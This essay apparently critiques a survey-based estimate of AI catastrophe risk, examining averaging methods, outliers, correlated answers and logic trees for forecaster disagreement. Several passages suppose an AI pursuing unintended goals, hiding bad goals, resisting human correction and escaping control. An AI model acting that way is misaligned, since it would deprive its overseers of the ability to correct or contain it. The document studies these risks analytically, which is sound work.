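
Answers to the individual steps are mostly high, and the geometric mean of odds gives extra influence to those close to 100%. When it is applied to the products, which are mostly low, it gives extra influence to those close to zero. The arithmetic mean is the same either way, as it was for the Drake equation, apart from a small difference due to missing answers. Carrying the whole distribution through the calculation therefore didn't lower the average risk.

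### Why the mean counts for a single event

Several replies to *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that if the 5,000 products represent worlds humanity might be living in, the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, about 9.7%. One commenter checked the headline figure of 1.6% against Bates's results, which gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is more than the headline figure.

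A commenter who worked at the foundation behind the Future Fund, but not on the prize, made the same point with a bet that wins $80 or loses $20. If the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the bet gains $5 on average, but someone using the geometric mean of odds would turn it down.

The objection doesn't apply to Sandberg and colleagues' work on the Drake equation. They started from an expected number of civilizations and wanted the probability that there were none, which the average alone doesn't give. Bates started from probabilities of the event itself, so averaging them gives the answer directly, whatever the shape of their distribution.

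Bates replied that the choice between the means mattered less than the distribution, because the best action depends on which world we are in. He compared AI risk to the risk of fire in a house that might have bad wiring. The owner first hears that the yearly risk is 10%. A builder then says it is 50% if an electrician called Smith did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. An insurer who can't find out who did the wiring should still charge for a 10% risk. But the owner now has a reason to find out, and can then either replace the wiring or stop worrying.

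That is a good argument for research into which world we live in, but it needs a distribution over facts that people can discover and can't change, and the survey's distribution may not be of that kind. As another commenter pointed out, a 75% chance that alignment is hopeless could mean a 75% chance that it is technically impossible. It could also mean a 75% chance that careless developers will have access to the technology, which governments could prevent. Both views produce the same survey answer, but only the first suggests that safety work is probably futile.

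### Outliers and correlated answers

The 1.6% also depends on a few people's extreme answers. When Bates repeated the calculation without them, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Answers still varied by an order of magnitude or more on only one of the six steps, whether humans could contain the AI. Bates had also changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, because 0% and 100% don't have usable odds. As a result, a person who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

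Random drawing spreads the low answers over too many forecasts. Ten of the 42 respondents gave all 19 of the probabilities below 10%. If those 19 were spread evenly over the six steps, about 38% of the simulated forecasts would contain at least one, compared with 24% of the respondents' own forecasts. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers avoids this problem and gives a geometric mean of odds of about 2.3%.

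The choice of respondents probably matters more than any of these corrections. A commenter cited a 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk. The lowest answer was 1.9%, and the typical answer was 20% to 40%. People who expect no catastrophe rarely choose that job, so the survey is weak evidence of what an impartial expert would conclude.

### Weighting the assumptions

A logic tree for AI catastrophe could start with three assumptions: capable AI arrives, it pursues goals that nobody intended, and humans fail to correct it. Separating them helps identify where forecasters disagree. In the follow-up to the tournament, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Because the two groups nearly agree on this, more evidence about whether such AI will arrive this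 century would hardly reduce their disagreement about catastrophe.

The first row of the next table gives these medians. The other two rows contain invented values, chosen so that the products match the groups' final estimates.

| Assumption | Skeptic | Concerned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI arrives by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| It pursues unintended goals | 4% | 50% | 27% |
| Humans fail to correct or contain it | 3.3% | 45% | 24% |
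| Catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 5.8% |

On these numbers, the two sides disagree only about goals and correction, and each accounts for a factor of about 13 between their estimates. An analyst can ask both sides for evidence on each. If new training methods halved the chance of unintended goals, both final estimates would halve.

The last column shows a problem with averaging each step separately, which gives 5.8% when the mean of the two final estimates is 10%. The lower figure comes from pairing the skeptic's view of one step with the concerned participant's view of the next. People who expect AI to acquire bad goals also tend to expect it to resist correction, perhaps because an AI with bad goals would have reasons to hide them. A tree can account for this by making the weights at the third fork depend on the branch taken at the second, but someone then has to estimate that dependence.

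A tree also leaves out any path that its author didn't think of. Bates's third step excludes cases where someone deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task, and respondents gave such cases a probability of more than one in three. Those cases count as safe in the result, although the AI might kill just as many people. The calculation also assumes that there will be only one advanced AI. If ten systems each had an independent 2% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escaping would be 18%.

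Whether the chain of required events leads to catastrophe or to survival can matter even more. One commenter drew six probabilities at random between 10% and 90% and multiplied them. This gives about 1.6% on average, the same as Bates's headline figure, without using any information about AI. But the concerned participants in the follow-up began their summary with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". If survival requires six things, each with an average chance of 50%, the same calculation gives a 98.4% chance of catastrophe. Giving the two structures equal weight results in 50%, and moving ten percentage points of weight from one to the other changes the result by almost ten points.

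Those weights are opinions too. Suppose everyone agreed that the risk is 50% if controlling advanced AI is hard and 0.1% if it is easy. The skeptics' 0.12% would then imply a 1 in 2,500 chance that it is hard, and the concerned group's 20% would imply a 40% chance. The disagreement would be just as large, but it would be about how hard control is, which researchers can study before any catastrophe. A skeptic would also have to explain why 1 in 2,500 is not too confident, given how often arguments turn out to be flawed, and a concerned participant would have to defend the 50%.

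The two groups would probably defend their weights differently. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each view assumes that certain past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI, and that assumption could have its own fork in the tree. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would probably shift the weights at that fork more than further theory, since the skeptics said real demonstrations would change their minds.
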